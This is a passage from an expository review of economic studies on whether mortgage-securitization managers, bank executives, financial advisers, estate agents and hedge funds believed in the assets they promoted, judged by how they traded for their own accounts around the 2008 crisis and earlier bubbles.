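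Of the 150 homes that managers bought in 2004–2006, they sold 30 (20%) during the next three years, compared with 9% for analysts and 7% for lawyers. These quick sales make it less likely that managers accepted a loss for the pleasure of living in a better house, which would make more sense for someone who planned to stay for many years. A second home that a manager bought in 2004–2005 was 18 percentage points more likely to be a condominium than one that an analyst bought, and it was no farther from the buyer's other homes. The researchers think that managers may have bought some of these condominiums to rent out. The property records don't show whether they had tenants, but if they did, the purchases were bets on housing and better evidence of the managers' optimism than a vacation home would be.

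The managers and analysts paid similar interest rates, and the typical loan was about 80% of the purchase price in every group throughout the decade. This makes it less likely that the managers expected prices to do poorly but bought anyway because they could borrow on better terms.

### Leaving the loss to the bank

More worryingly, the managers may have seen the danger but expected lenders to bear most of the losses. In some American states, when a borrower defaults on a home loan, the lender can in practice take the house but little else. Suppose a manager believed there was an 80% chance that a $1 million house would gain 10% and a 20% chance that it would lose 30%. His expected gain would be $20,000. If he put down $200,000 and could walk away from the loan, he could lose at most his deposit, and his expected gain would rise to $40,000. He could therefore sensibly buy while thinking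 a crash quite possible.

Someone planning this would borrow as much as possible and buy where lenders had little power to pursue him. The managers did not take out proportionally larger loans than other people. In 2004–2005 their purchases were about 8 percentage points more likely than the analysts' to be in states where lenders had difficulty pursuing borrowers, allowing for where they already owned property. That difference could easily be chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a mild preference for such states.

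Managers could also have taken money out of their homes by refinancing with a larger loan. In 2005 the managers who refinanced increased their debts somewhat more than the analysts did, but again the difference was not significant. Refinancing would also have been a poor way to escape a crash, because lenders can often go after a borrower's other assets to recover such loans.

The tests therefore give no good evidence that managers planned to leave their losses to the banks, but managers may still have had milder worries. The imaginary buyer would have made money on average even without the option to walk away, so a manager could have bought a home while believing there was a one-in-five chance of a crash. That risk would hardly deter some home buyers, but it would matter a great deal to an investor who had bought a mortgage security because it was supposed to be almost risk-free. The researchers'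 definition of full awareness does not cover a manager who held this view and kept quiet about it at work.

### Sales after the peak

The managers sold slightly more than the control groups once prices had started to fall. In 2008 they sold 6.1 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, compared with 3.8 for the analysts. This could mean they recognised the crash earlier than others, even if they had missed the bubble.

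Cheng and colleagues used LinkedIn employment histories to separate people who left an employer in 2007 or 2008 from people who stayed. Counting every kind of home sale, managers who stayed sold 7.3 homes a year per 100 homeowners, close to the analysts' 6.1. Among those who left, managers sold 18.7 and analysts 7.1. If better foresight explained the managers' sales, managers who kept their jobs should also have sold at a clearly higher rate than analysts. The researchers conclude that the managers who sold had overextended themselves, probably because they had expected their high incomes to last.

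LinkedIn profiles don't reliably show whether people lost their jobs or chose to move, and the researchers counted both as job losses. There were also few sales. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with managers having foreseen the crash and waiting for the right moment to sell.

### Limits of the evidence

The researchers could not see whether managers hedged their purchases elsewhere. They doubt many did, partly because attempts to create markets for insuring against falling house prices had attracted few traders.

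The sample also comes from people who were still going to securitization conferences in January 2006, so it would miss anyone who had recognised the bubble in 2004 and left the business. The study can show a lack of special foresight only among those who remained.

The purchases also show little about what managers thought of subprime loans, which were made to people with poor credit, because few managers would have needed one. They could have been confident in the housing market and still knowingly sold poor securities.

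Cheng and colleagues do not rule out moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. They argue that bad incentives and mistaken beliefs can reinforce each other, since a lender paid to approve doubtful loans will find it easier to do so if he also thinks house prices never fall. Some readers drew a stronger conclusion from the paper. The full title of Marginal Revolution's blog post about it, *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs* (2014), adds "not moral hazard".

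### The real-estate lawyers who disappeared

Even if the managers were sincere, they may have made an error that anyone with their information would have made. The best evidence against this is a comparison with real-estate lawyers that Cheng and colleagues included in their 2012 draft but not in the published paper. The lawyers' trades did between 2.6 and 2.8 percentage points better than the managers', depending on how the researchers valued the homes. Real-estate lawyers also did about 2 points better than other lawyers, so the result was not simply due to lawyers being cautious.

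The draft had only 81 real-estate lawyers. They appeared cautious partly because none of them bought a first home in 2004 or 2005, but only 23 were in a position to do so each year. If they had bought at the same rate as other lawyers, they would have made about three purchases in 2004 and two in 2005, so a handful of decisions could have changed this part of the result.

By March 2013, the abstract of Cheng and colleagues' working paper no longer mentioned real-estate lawyers. For the published study, they excluded real-estate specialists from the lawyer group, as they explain in the data appendix. They did not study those lawyers separately, even in the supplementary tests.

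The researchers also changed their conclusion, from saying in the draft that the lawyers' success cast doubt on the view that nobody could have predicted the crisis to leaving honest error open as a possibility in the published paper. The lawyers' results still hint that informed outsiders did better, but they don't help much in deciding between honest error and motivated belief.

### Sellers and buyers of mortgage securities

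In the published paper, 161 of the 400 managers worked on the sell side, at firms that issued mortgage securities, and 239 on the buy side, at firms that invested in them. According to a common account of the crisis, the sell-side managers knew that the loans were worse than their credit ratings implied. If so, they should have been among the first to worry about housing in general, and should have done better on their own homes than the buy-side managers did.

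Trading homes cost the sellers 7.2 percentage points compared with never trading, and the buyers 1.6. After adjusting for age, the gap was 6.0 points and unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern was similar among the publicly traded firms. People at the third of firms whose shares performed worst between July 2007 and December 2008 did 6.7 points worse with their homes than people at the third whose shares performed best.

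This counts against knowing denial, at least about house prices in general. It also fits awkwardly with honest error, since the sellers probably knew at least as much about the loans as their customers did. Motivated belief explains it more easily. Sellers have to persuade investors that mortgages are safe, and the experiments with debaters and paid persuaders suggest that preparing to persuade others can change a person's own beliefs. The result for failing firms also fits Bénabou's model, in which people are most likely to share in denial when their colleagues' mistakes could ruin them.

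The evidence is weaker than the 6-point gap makes it look. Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to wealthier people and valued each home at its actual price, so a few expensive houses could have had a large effect. When they gave every home the same starting value instead, the gap between sellers and buyers shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. The gap between failing and successful firms fell to 4.8 points, which was borderline significant. The gap between managers and analysts hardly changed, at 2.5 points.

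The sellers may also have been unlucky in where they lived. Even if neither group had traded, the homes that sellers already owned in 2000 would have left them about 3 points behind the buyers over the decade. The performance measure subtracts this difference, but any property that sellers later bought nearby would have been in the same weak markets.

The same pattern could appear if people who were already confident about housing took jobs selling mortgage securities, or joined the firms that bet most heavily on them. The study has no data on what they thought about housing before they took those jobs.

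## Bank executives' dealings in their own shares before 2008

The managers who bought houses during the boom ranked well below the people who ran their firms. A bank's chief executive sees reports from every division and usually has a large part of his wealth in the bank's shares. American executives must report their trades in those shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so researchers can check who sold before the crash, but they disagree about what the trades show, partly because they looked at different years.

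### The chief executives who kept their shares

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 95 American banks, including the large investment banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in his bank worth $35.6 million, about eight times his pay for that year. Few held shares only because they had to. Companies that set a minimum typically ask a chief executive to own shares worth three to five times his base salary, and the median chief executive in the study owned shares worth more than 25 times his.

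Fahlenbrach and Stulz found trading records for 88 of these executives. More than three-quarters reported no sales in 2007 or 2008. On average, they started with shares worth $61.5 million and lost $31.5 million, nearly all of it on shares they never sold. A few executives with very large holdings raised that average, and the median loss was $5.1 million. Their options, which gave them the right to buy shares at a fixed price, also did badly. At the end of 2006, the fixed price was higher than the market price for only 12% of the options the banks had granted by then. Two years later, the figure was about 70%.

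Executives can protect themselves against a falling share price without selling, but they have to report the contracts they use. Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched for such contracts and found none.

Someone who expected his bank to fail would be unlikely to keep tens of millions of dollars in it, so this is good evidence that in 2007 most chief executives did not expect a collapse. It is weaker evidence about what they thought earlier. House prices peaked in the second quarter of 2006, and a chief executive who had sold half his shares in 2005 would appear in this study only as having kept a smaller holding.

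Banks also did worse in the crisis when their chief executives had more money at stake. The researchers measured this stake by how much the chief executive would gain from a 1% rise in the share price. When that gain was one standard deviation larger, the bank's return was 9.6 percentage points lower. If chief executives had thought their mortgage business was dangerous, those with the most to lose should have been the most careful. The result fits Bénabou's prediction that people who have invested more gain more by ignoring a warning. But a high share price also makes a stake larger, and the link with returns was not statistically significant when the stake was measured as a percentage of the bank.

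### What two of them had already taken out

James Cayne of Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had the two largest stakes in that sample, worth $1,062 million and $911.5 million. Both banks failed in 2008, and newspaper columnists cited the fortunes the two men lost as proof that pay had not driven the risks they took. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up what the top five executives at each bank had received from 2000 until the bank failed. The figures for the two chief executives, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

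| | Cayne | Fuld |
|---|---|---|
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | 360 | 301 |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 88 | 62 |
| Cash from selling shares, after the cost of using options | 289 | 461 |
| Value left after the collapse | 12 | 0 |
| Gain over the whole period | 28 | 222 |
| Fall from the 2007 peak in the value of shares still held | over 900 | 931 |

The last two rows are both correct because they start from different dates. Each bank's share price roughly quadrupled between January 2000 and January 2007, so most of what the two men lost was wealth they had gained since 2000. Between 2000 and 2007, Fuld sold 12.4 million shares, more than the 10.9 million he still held in 2008. Cayne sold 2.7 million and kept 5.7 million. Without his bonuses, Cayne would have ended up about $60 million worse off.

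The top five executives at Bear Stearns together took out about $1.46 billion, having started with holdings worth about $800 million. At Lehman, the figures were about $1.01 billion and $600 million.

Bebchuk and colleagues say the unsold shares show that these executives did not see the collapse coming. They argue that a person who can cash in gains every year and never has to return a bonus has an incentive, whether or not he thinks about it, to accept some risk of disaster later. They acknowledge that an executive who saw no risk would have behaved the same way under any pay scheme.

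The yearly sales figures are not clear evidence that the executives were alarmed. Fuld's sales rose from $20 million in 2004 to $99 million in 2005 and $109 million in 2006, which looks like an attempt to sell near the peak. But Cayne's fell from $67 million in 2003 to $25 million in 2005 and $12 million in 2006, even though his bank was the first to fail.

Fuld's sales may also have increased because of the timing of Lehman's share awards and options. Lehman made its executives wait five years before selling share awards, so those for 2000 became saleable at the end of November 2005. It had also granted five-year options in February 2000, which executives would have had to use by about February 2005. At least 4.6 million of Fuld's remaining shares had passed their waiting period by January 2008, but he sold none of them before the bankruptcy.

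### A larger group, and the choice of starting year

*Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2010) extended the comparison to 14 institutions at the centre of the crisis, including Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Countrywide and AIG. Between 2000 and 2008, their chief executives bought shares in the open market 73 times, for $36 million, and sold 2,048 times, for $3,467 million. They made $1,771 million from these trades after the cost of buying shares and exercising options, and received another $891 million in salaries and cash bonuses. They lost $2,013 million on their shares in 2008, leaving a net gain of $649 million.

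The chief executives gained about $52 million if the count starts in 2002 but lost $412 million if it starts in 2004. Without Lehman, they would also show a gain from 2004.

Estimates of what an executive gained or lost also depend on the method. Bhagat and Bolton calculate that Lehman's chief executive lost $311 million over 2000–2008, while Bebchuk and colleagues calculate that he gained $222 million, but neither figure measures what he believed. The figures differ because Bebchuk and colleagues compare what he received with what he owned at the start, whereas Bhagat and Bolton set the cash he received against the fall in his shares during 2008, much of which wiped out gains he had made since 2000.

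Bhagat and Bolton nevertheless use the totals to choose between two explanations. If executives knowingly took bad risks at the shareholders' expense, they should have come out ahead while long-term shareholders lost. If nobody foresaw the risks, both should have lost. But a chief executive who suspected nothing would also have come out ahead if he received much of his pay in shares and sold some every year to buy a house or diversify his investments. A positive total shows that a bank paid its chief executive well before it got into trouble, which is compatible with honest error.

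Their comparison with other banks is more useful because it tests whether the selling was unusual. At the 14 institutions, the median chief executive's net sales over 2000–2008 were 60% of his initial holding. The figure was 18% at 49 lenders that later received government rescue money and 4% at 37 that received none. The difference is large, but it may partly reflect how the biggest banks paid their executives. An executive who starts with $10 million in shares, receives another $10 million as pay and sells $6 million has a ratio of 60%, even though he ends up with more shares than he started with.

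The working paper's abstract says that pay incentives led to excessive risk-taking, but the published version, *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2014), reports only that the two are correlated.

### Whether early sales predicted the worst banks

Total share sales combine those that executives made for ordinary reasons with any they made because they feared the price would fall. One way to separate the two is to check whether executives sold more at the banks that later did worst. Ordinary reasons for selling should be about as common at those banks as at others, so if sales predict losses, some of the sellers probably knew about problems at their banks.

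In *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, Peydró, Akin and Marin (2016) studied 170 listed American banks. For each bank, they added up the shares that its top executives (the chairman, chief executive, finance chief, operating chief and president) sold between January 2005 and March 2006, just before house prices peaked, and compared the total with sales in 2004. They then looked at how the bank's shares performed between July 2007 and December 2008.

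A one-standard-deviation larger increase in executives' selling was associated with a return 7.33 percentage points lower for their bank during the crisis, when the average return was −28%. Among the half of banks with the most property lending, the difference was 13.33 points, about a third of those banks' average loss. Among the other half, executives' sales did not predict returns.

Sales by independent directors and by officers below the top five did not predict returns either. This pattern fits selling on private information, since the top executives knew the most about the bank and the property lenders had the most to hide. A general wish to diversify would not obviously produce it.

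Top executives sold more shares in the later period at 71% of the banks, but this is poor evidence of widespread alarm. The researchers compared 15 months with an earlier 12, so a team that sold at a steady rate would show a 25% increase. They also chose banks where at least one top executive had sold during the later period, although they report that dropping this condition did not change their main results. The evidence of foresight comes from the differences between banks, which the longer window would not explain.

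The median top team sold shares worth only 0.12% of its bank over the 15 months. In Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample of generally larger banks, the median chief executive alone owned 0.4% of the bank. The published estimates imply that one standard deviation of extra selling was about 0.45% of a bank's value, nearly four times the median team's total sales. The result therefore probably depends a good deal on teams that sold unusually heavily, though the researchers found much the same when they counted transactions instead of adding up their value.

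### Why the executives might have stopped selling

Peydró and colleagues see no conflict between their findings and those of Fahlenbrach and Stulz. They rely on a theory by Marin and Olivier in which insiders who expect trouble sell well in advance and then stop. Selling too much would alarm investors, and selling on important private information is illegal, so executives have more reason to hold back as the bad news becomes clearer inside the bank. If the theory is right, a study that begins in 2007 will miss the informative sales. Consistent with the theory, Peydró and colleagues found that sales between April 2006 and June 2007 did not predict returns in the crisis.

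If executives with foresight both sell early and hold late, keeping shares in 2007 is no longer evidence of sincerity, and the theory can be made to fit almost any trading record. The link that Peydró and colleagues found between early sales and later returns gives the theory some support, because they could have found none. Still, fear of prosecution can more easily explain why an executive stopped selling in 2007 than why he kept hundreds of millions of dollars in the bank's shares in 2005, when he was free to sell more.

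Cziraki (2018), in *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, found no difference before 2006 between the trading of insiders at banks with high and low exposure to housing. From mid-2006, when house prices first declined, insiders at high-exposure banks were 20% more likely to sell, and the pattern was stronger among chief executives. A strategy that followed insiders' trades during 2006 would have earned a risk-adjusted return of over 40% in the crisis. Cziraki concludes that insiders revised their view of their banks' investments after the housing market turned.

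Peydró and colleagues' study suggests that top executives understood the danger while house prices were still rising. Cziraki's suggests that they learned of it from falling prices, as an honest observer might, and then acted faster than the public. Peydró and colleagues, who had an earlier draft of Cziraki's study, attribute the disagreement to their larger sample, their focus on the top five executives and their use of the full range of bank returns, where Cziraki compares two groups. The studies may disagree less than they seem to, because the first three months of 2006 fall in both predictive periods. But the divergence Cziraki finds begins in mid-2006, exactly when Peydró and colleagues find that sales carry no information. Until someone runs both methods on the same banks, the claim that executives saw trouble before the peak rests mainly on Peydró and colleagues' study.

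### Other reasons to sell

Bank executives have good reasons to sell their bank's shares even if they think the bank is sound. Their salary, bonus and reputation already depend on the bank, so it is imprudent to keep most of their savings in its shares too. Bhagat and Bolton make this point and add that people paid in shares have to sell them to get cash. Executives may also need money for the tax due when they exercise options or their share awards vest. Options expire, so executives must decide whether to exercise them by a date the bank set years earlier. Some executives also sell on a schedule set in advance, and a sale in 2006 under a 2005 plan is at best evidence of what they thought in 2005.

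These motives make the amount an executive sold an unreliable measure of how worried he was. They are a weaker objection to the studies that found sales predicted losses, since a motive could explain that result only if it had been stronger at the banks that later did worst.

Pay is the most plausible alternative explanation for the link between executives' share sales and their banks' later losses. Banks that lent heavily on property made large profits in the boom and may have given their executives more shares and options, which the executives then sold. When Peydró and colleagues excluded option-related sales, the link became about 18% stronger, and the option-related sales alone did not predict later losses. The link also remained after they adjusted for executives' total pay, but they had the data to do this for only 44 banks, most of them large.

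A rising share price is another possible innocent explanation. It gives an executive more reason to sell, because more of his savings are then tied up in one company, and the banks whose shares had risen most may have had the furthest to fall. The researchers controlled for each bank's return in 2004, its size and its share price relative to the book value of its assets. They report that the results also held when they measured these characteristics at the end of 2005 or 2006. This makes an innocent explanation harder to sustain, though regulatory filings do not show whether an executive sold for personal reasons, such as retiring or buying property.

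Executives' reasons for holding shares are just as mixed as their reasons for selling. Heavy selling by a chief executive signals to investors that he has lost confidence, which can hurt the bank and the value of his remaining shares. Loyalty can also keep executives from selling, which is why Cheng and colleagues preferred to study homes. Even without loyalty, keeping a share is weaker evidence of optimism than buying a house, because it requires no action.

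### A risky bank and a national crash

Even if the early sales did reflect private information, the top executives may have known only that their own bank was riskier than investors thought. An example from Bhagat and Bolton shows how this could lead executives to sell only some of their shares. Suppose that each year a trading strategy has a five-in-six chance of gaining $500 million and a one-in-six chance of losing $5 billion, for an average loss of $417 million. Outsiders think the possible loss is only $1 billion, which would mean an average gain of $250 million, so they overvalue the shares.

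A chief executive who knows the true figures has a reason to sell, but he also has an 83% chance of a good year and a 58% chance of three in a row. He could sell some shares each year, keep others because he has to or because heavy selling would look bad, and still be surprised by when the loss happens. This is a reasonable description of a steady seller but a poor one of Cayne, who sold less as the peak approached and kept a stake worth about $1 billion.

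Peydró and colleagues' test compares banks with each other, so it detects this relative kind of knowledge. Executives could have produced the result by recognising that their own bank had lent more recklessly than its rivals, without having any view on national house prices. The researchers acknowledge that heavier selling at the riskier banks does not imply that the executives there were better forecasters. The median bank in their sample had $2.2 billion in assets, 48% of them in property loans, and was closer to a regional lender than to Lehman. Its executives could have worried about local builders without expecting a financial crisis.

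The banks' behaviour fits this limited kind of worry. In the published version of their study, Akin, Marín and Peydró (2020) report that banks whose executives had sold more shares did not reduce their exposure to property, their borrowing or their dividends. The researchers see a conflict of interest, in which executives protected themselves and left the bank exposed. They also accept that loans take time to run off, that cutting a dividend frightens investors, and that a manager may not want to fall behind competitors during a boom. An executive who thought his bank was somewhat risky but the risk was worth taking would have made the same choices.

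### Combining the shares with the homes

The early share sales do not contradict the evidence from the securitization managers' homes. The share sellers were more senior and were trading a different asset. The value of a bank's shares depends on the bank's own loans and debts, while the value of a house depends on local property prices. The home study tested whether managers expected a large and imminent fall in housing, while the share studies tested whether executives could tell a weak bank from a stronger one.

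The table sets four possible combinations of belief against the main findings.

| What people believed | Managers bought homes | Most chief executives kept their shares | Top teams sold more at banks that later did worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top executives and managers all expected a national crash | Does not fit | Fits only if fear of the law or of alarming investors held them back | Fits |
| Nobody saw unusual risk anywhere | Fits | Fits | Fits only if some other motive was stronger at those banks |
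| Some top executives thought their own bank riskier than investors did, but expected no national crash | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A few top executives expected a crash, and others did not | Fits | Fits for the majority | Fits |

The third combination needs the fewest extra assumptions. The fourth is hard to rule out, because a few well-informed people could drive an average across 170 banks while most of their peers suspected nothing. If Cziraki's timing is right, the third combination would apply only from mid-2006, and the second would be close to the truth before then.

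An executive in the third group sincerely believed that house prices would hold up when he told investors so. If he also told them that his bank had its risks under control, while selling his shares because he doubted it, that was knowing denial. His trades alone cannot show whether he had admitted the doubt to himself, because someone who wants to keep believing in his bank can describe each sale as sensible diversification.

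## Advisers, estate agents and fund managers trading for themselves

The securitization managers bought houses near the top of the market, and most bank chief executives kept their shares. If insiders in every trade backed its optimism with their own money, the own-account test might be unable to detect disbelief. Studies of other trades suggest that the test can detect it. Estate agents sell their own homes differently from their clients' homes, although financial advisers buy for themselves the expensive funds they sell to clients. Some investors have also knowingly bought overpriced assets, so a purchase doesn't always indicate belief.

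### What financial advisers bought for themselves

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses trading records for more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients at two large Canadian firms from 1999 to 2013. The records include most of the advisers' personal accounts, which clients could see only if the adviser chose to show them.

These advisers were paid by commission. For one common type of fund, the fund company typically paid the adviser 5% of the amount the client invested, plus 0.5% of the client's holding each year, according to a fuller draft by Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018). A cynical adviser would have sold such funds to clients and put his own savings into index funds, which track a market instead of paying a manager to choose investments. More than half of the 100 largest Canadian fund families offered a passive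 fund of this kind.

The table gives the draft's averages for clients, advisers, and advisers who left the industry. The researchers ranked each fund by its return over the previous year, and by its fee compared with other funds in the same asset class. A higher rank means a higher return or fee.

| | Clients | Advisers | Leavers while advising | Leavers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases in actively managed funds | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 98.6% |
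| Past-return rank of funds bought | 60 | 63 | 63 | 58 |
| Fee rank of funds bought | 43 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Annual fee | 2.36% | 2.43% | 2.47% | 2.33% |
| Share of portfolio traded each year | 32% | 40% | 35% | 53% |

The advisers almost never bought index funds, and they paid slightly higher fees than their clients. They often bought the same funds as their clients. Only 20% of their purchases were of funds that no client of theirs held or was buying at the time.

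After adjusting for risk, Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers and their clients both earned about 3% a year less than passive benchmarks, even counting the commissions advisers received on their own purchases. Fees explain most of this shortfall, because neither group's returns before fees differed clearly from the benchmarks. The average adviser had C$112,100 in his account, so his choices cost him roughly C$3,400 a year.

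The records cover only accounts at the adviser's own firm, so an adviser who privately preferred index funds could have held them elsewhere. But that would not explain why he also kept a six-figure sum in funds he thought were bad.

Advisers probably didn't buy the same funds as their clients just so that they could tell clients they owned them too. If they had, the funds they bought only for themselves should have been better. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that those funds were more expensive and riskier, and that advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. Advisers whose own savings were large compared with their clients' also invested more like their clients, even though buying funds for show would have cost them more.

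### After the commissions stop

An adviser who leaves the industry no longer has clients to impress, so if he had been buying expensive funds only to help him sell them, he should stop buying them. Unlike the mortgage bankers, advisers leave one at a time while the industry carries on, so their commissions don't end just as a lot of bad news about their product arrives.

The researchers observed more than 400 advisers who stopped advising, nearly 90% of whom kept a portfolio at their old firm. They went on buying actively managed funds with above-average past returns (last column of the table). The fees they paid fell a little, but only because they moved some money into bonds. The figures on purchases come from fewer than 200 people, but forgetting about old investments or avoiding a charge for selling them can't explain new purchases.

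This is good evidence against knowing denial, but weaker evidence on whether pay had influenced the advisers' beliefs. Motivated belief may fade slowly, and an adviser can have reasons other than money to hold on to it. If someone who has spent 20 years putting neighbours and relatives into expensive funds switched to an index fund, he would have to admit that he had cost them a good deal of money.

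About 160 of the advisers in the draft had been clients of the same firms before they took the job, which gives some evidence of what they believed beforehand. They were already buying almost nothing but actively managed funds. The fees they paid changed by 0.13 percentage points when they became advisers, more than chance would easily explain, but the draft's text describes a fall while the column headings in its table imply a rise. Even if fees rose, these advisers' investing habits mostly predated the job.

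This seems to favour selection over motivated belief, but the future advisers' early portfolios may not have been their own idea. Advisers strongly influence what clients buy. When an adviser died, retired or left, and his clients moved to a new one, the overlap between their purchases and the new adviser's rose more than fourfold. A client who later became an adviser had probably been taking advice from someone at the firm, so his early purchases may reflect that person's beliefs.

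Advisers may also have believed what nearly everyone around them believed. Index funds had only 1.5% of the Canadian fund market, compared with 9% in the United States, so becoming an adviser in Canada did not require unusual faith in actively managed funds. But the market share is not independent evidence of what other Canadians believed, because advisers sold them much of what they bought. The study therefore shows that most of these advisers were sincere and does not explain how they came to be wrong.

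The result also suits the industry, because it implies that banning commissions would improve advice less than regulators hope. The published paper discloses that five financial institutions gave one researcher's university C$55,000 along with data. Another researcher was a partner at an investment firm, and he states that no third party had a right to review the paper before publication. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier draft, put more emphasis on conflicts of interest and reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. An average across thousands of people can also hide a dishonest minority, and the 2018 draft accepts that conflicts may be decisive for some advisers.

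### Estate agents selling their own homes

Estate agents are also paid to give advice, but they profit when a client is pessimistic. An agent gains if the seller believes the current offer is about as good as he will get.

Suppose an agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price, and waiting another week or two would raise the price of a $300,000 house by 3.7%, or $11,100. The agent would receive only about $167 of that, so he might prefer to close the deal and move on to the next client rather than do more viewings and phone calls. When he sells his own house, he keeps nearly all of the $11,100.

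Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared homes that estate agents sold for clients with the agents' own homes. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after controlling for observed differences between the houses. Han and Hong (2020) cite an earlier study by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas that found the same pattern.

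The higher price and longer wait together suggest that agents held out for better offers when the money was theirs, and therefore that they knew waiting was often worthwhile. Features that don't appear in the data, such as new kitchens or quiet gardens, could explain the higher price alone, but they give no obvious reason for a fairly priced house to take longer to sell.

Agents may also have been more patient for innocent reasons. A client with a new job in another city may need to sell by a certain date, while an agent can probably arrange his own move more conveniently. He may also work harder on his own sale, which would raise the price even if he never gave clients bad advice. These explanations could account for some of the gap, but they could account for all of it only if clients were typically happy to give up 3.7% of the price of a house to save nine and a half days.

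Even if estate agents did give clients worse advice than they followed themselves, they may not have been lying. An agent can tell himself that most clients hate uncertainty and would rather have the matter settled. The comparison shows whether he applies a different standard to his own sale than to theirs. The Canadian advisers showed no such difference, although they too had a financial reason for one.

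### Why a doubter might buy

The estate agents' behaviour is easy to interpret because they had no reason to hold out for a better offer unless they expected one. Buying a share is harder to interpret, because the buyer may only expect to resell it at a higher price.

Suppose a share costs $100 and an investor thinks it is really worth $40. He believes there is a 10% chance that the price will fall to $40 within the next month, and that otherwise it will rise by 10%. If he buys now and sells in a month, he can expect on average:

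0.9 × $110 + 0.1 × $40 = $103

He makes an average profit of $3 on a share that he considers worth less than half its price. If he bet against the share by selling it short (borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later), he would lose $3 on average, before any borrowing costs. He does better by acting like a believer until the crash becomes more likely.

He should sell if he thinks the chance of a crash within the month is above about 14%, where the average outcome falls to $100. If the price has climbed to $200, the threshold drops to about 11%, because the share has further to fall. His decision depends much more on when he expects the crash than on whether he expects one.

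The best time for a doubter to sell depends on when other doubters sell. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) summarises a model by Abreu and Brunnermeier in which no single investor is large enough to burst a bubble. At the end of the 1990s, even the largest hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients and institutions) rarely had more than $20 billion, while the shares on the Nasdaq exchange were worth over $5 trillion. In the model, the price falls only when enough investors sell at about the same time, and none of them knows when the others will sell. An investor who thinks the others will hold for now has a reason to hold too, which helps to keep the bubble going.

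A doubter of this kind and a believer may buy the same share on the same day, but they prepare to sell it differently and would sell it for different reasons. The doubter needs to be able to sell quickly, so he should avoid anything that is slow or expensive to sell. He should reduce his holding when he thinks other investors are losing confidence, even if he has learned nothing new about the company. After the crash, a believer who thinks the share is worth $150 sees a bargain at $60, while the doubter still thinks it is too expensive. If the doubter is any good at timing, he should also have made money over the whole episode.

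### Hedge funds in technology shares

Brunnermeier and Nagel looked for this behaviour in the quarterly filings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They focused on the 20% of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. These shares quadrupled in about two years, peaked in March 2000 and lost more than half of the gain by the end of that year.

Between June and September 1999 the managers raised the proportion of their holdings in these shares from 16% to 29%, while the proportion of the whole market's value that they made up rose only from 14% to 17%. The filings omit bets against shares, but the funds' returns rose and fell with technology share prices, which means that the managers had not cancelled out their holdings by selling short elsewhere.

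As a group, the managers were not especially good at timing the crash. Their holdings were largest relative to the market in September 1999, six months before the peak, but in March 2000 they still had 31% in these shares, against 21% for the market. They did better with individual companies, where they tended to cut their holdings in a share before its price collapsed and move into others that were still rising. A portfolio that copied their holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter in technology, but would not have beaten them in other parts of the market.

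A general talent for picking shares would probably have produced gains outside technology too. The managers seem to have been good at anticipating other investors' enthusiasm, a skill needed to ride a bubble. But a manager could trade this way by following trends, without any view of what the shares were worth. Brunnermeier and Nagel start by assuming that the managers knew about the bubble, and conclude that unawareness can't simply explain their holdings. Stanford GSB (2005), the business school where Nagel taught, made the stronger claim that the study had found the managers were "amply aware" of the overpricing.

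Stanley Druckenmiller, then chief investment officer at Soros Fund Management, said his firm had called the bursting of the internet bubble too early in 1999. Of the few large funds that resisted the boom, Tiger Management had the least exposure to technology, and it closed before prices fell. Investors often withdraw money from a fund that lags behind its rivals, so a manager who is right about a bubble can lose his business before it bursts.

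This pressure also makes the hedge funds' trades a poor guide to what their managers would have done with their own savings. The managers were investing mainly other people's money, and some may have bought technology shares because their clients would have left if they hadn't. Their buying is still evidence that a doubter can have good business reasons to join a bubble.

*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) reports that hedge funds were the most aggressive institutional buyers while prices were rising. It also found that when prices turned in March 2000, institutional investors sold heavily while individuals bought faster than before.

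### A bank in the South Sea bubble

In 1720 Hoare's Bank, a young London bank, used its own money rather than clients' money to trade shares in the South Sea Company, whose price soared and then collapsed within the year. Using a record of the bank's daily trades, Temin and Voth (2004) argue in *Riding the South Sea Bubble* that it knew a bubble was in progress and invested anyway because doing so was profitable. They also argue that neither restrictions on short selling nor conflicts between managers and owners constrained the bank, so it could have bet against the shares instead of buying them.

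One bank is weak evidence of how common this was, and a bank that tried the same thing but sold too late would have been less likely to survive and leave ledgers for historians to study. But this case does show that an informed investor can buy into a bubble with its own money while believing that the price is too high.

Riding a bubble weakens the own-account test most where the asset is easy to sell. It makes doubters more likely to buy, so by the earlier arithmetic on house purchases, each purchase is weaker evidence of belief. It is a poor explanation for the securitization managers' purchases, because houses take months and considerable expense to sell, and the managers' trades left them worse off than if they had never traded. It could explain why a bank executive who thought his shares were overpriced would keep them for another year, but not why so many executives still held theirs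 at the end of 2008.

### Which trades seem to produce sincere belief

The advisers and the estate agents both had better information than their clients and a financial reason to mislead them, but the agents could learn more easily from experience. An agent sees many houses sell and can watch what happens when an owner refuses an offer, often within weeks. An adviser has to judge a fund from returns that fluctuate for years. He also never receives a bill, because the fund company takes its fee out of the fund's value every day, and this hidden cost makes it easier for him to stay sincerely wrong about the fund.

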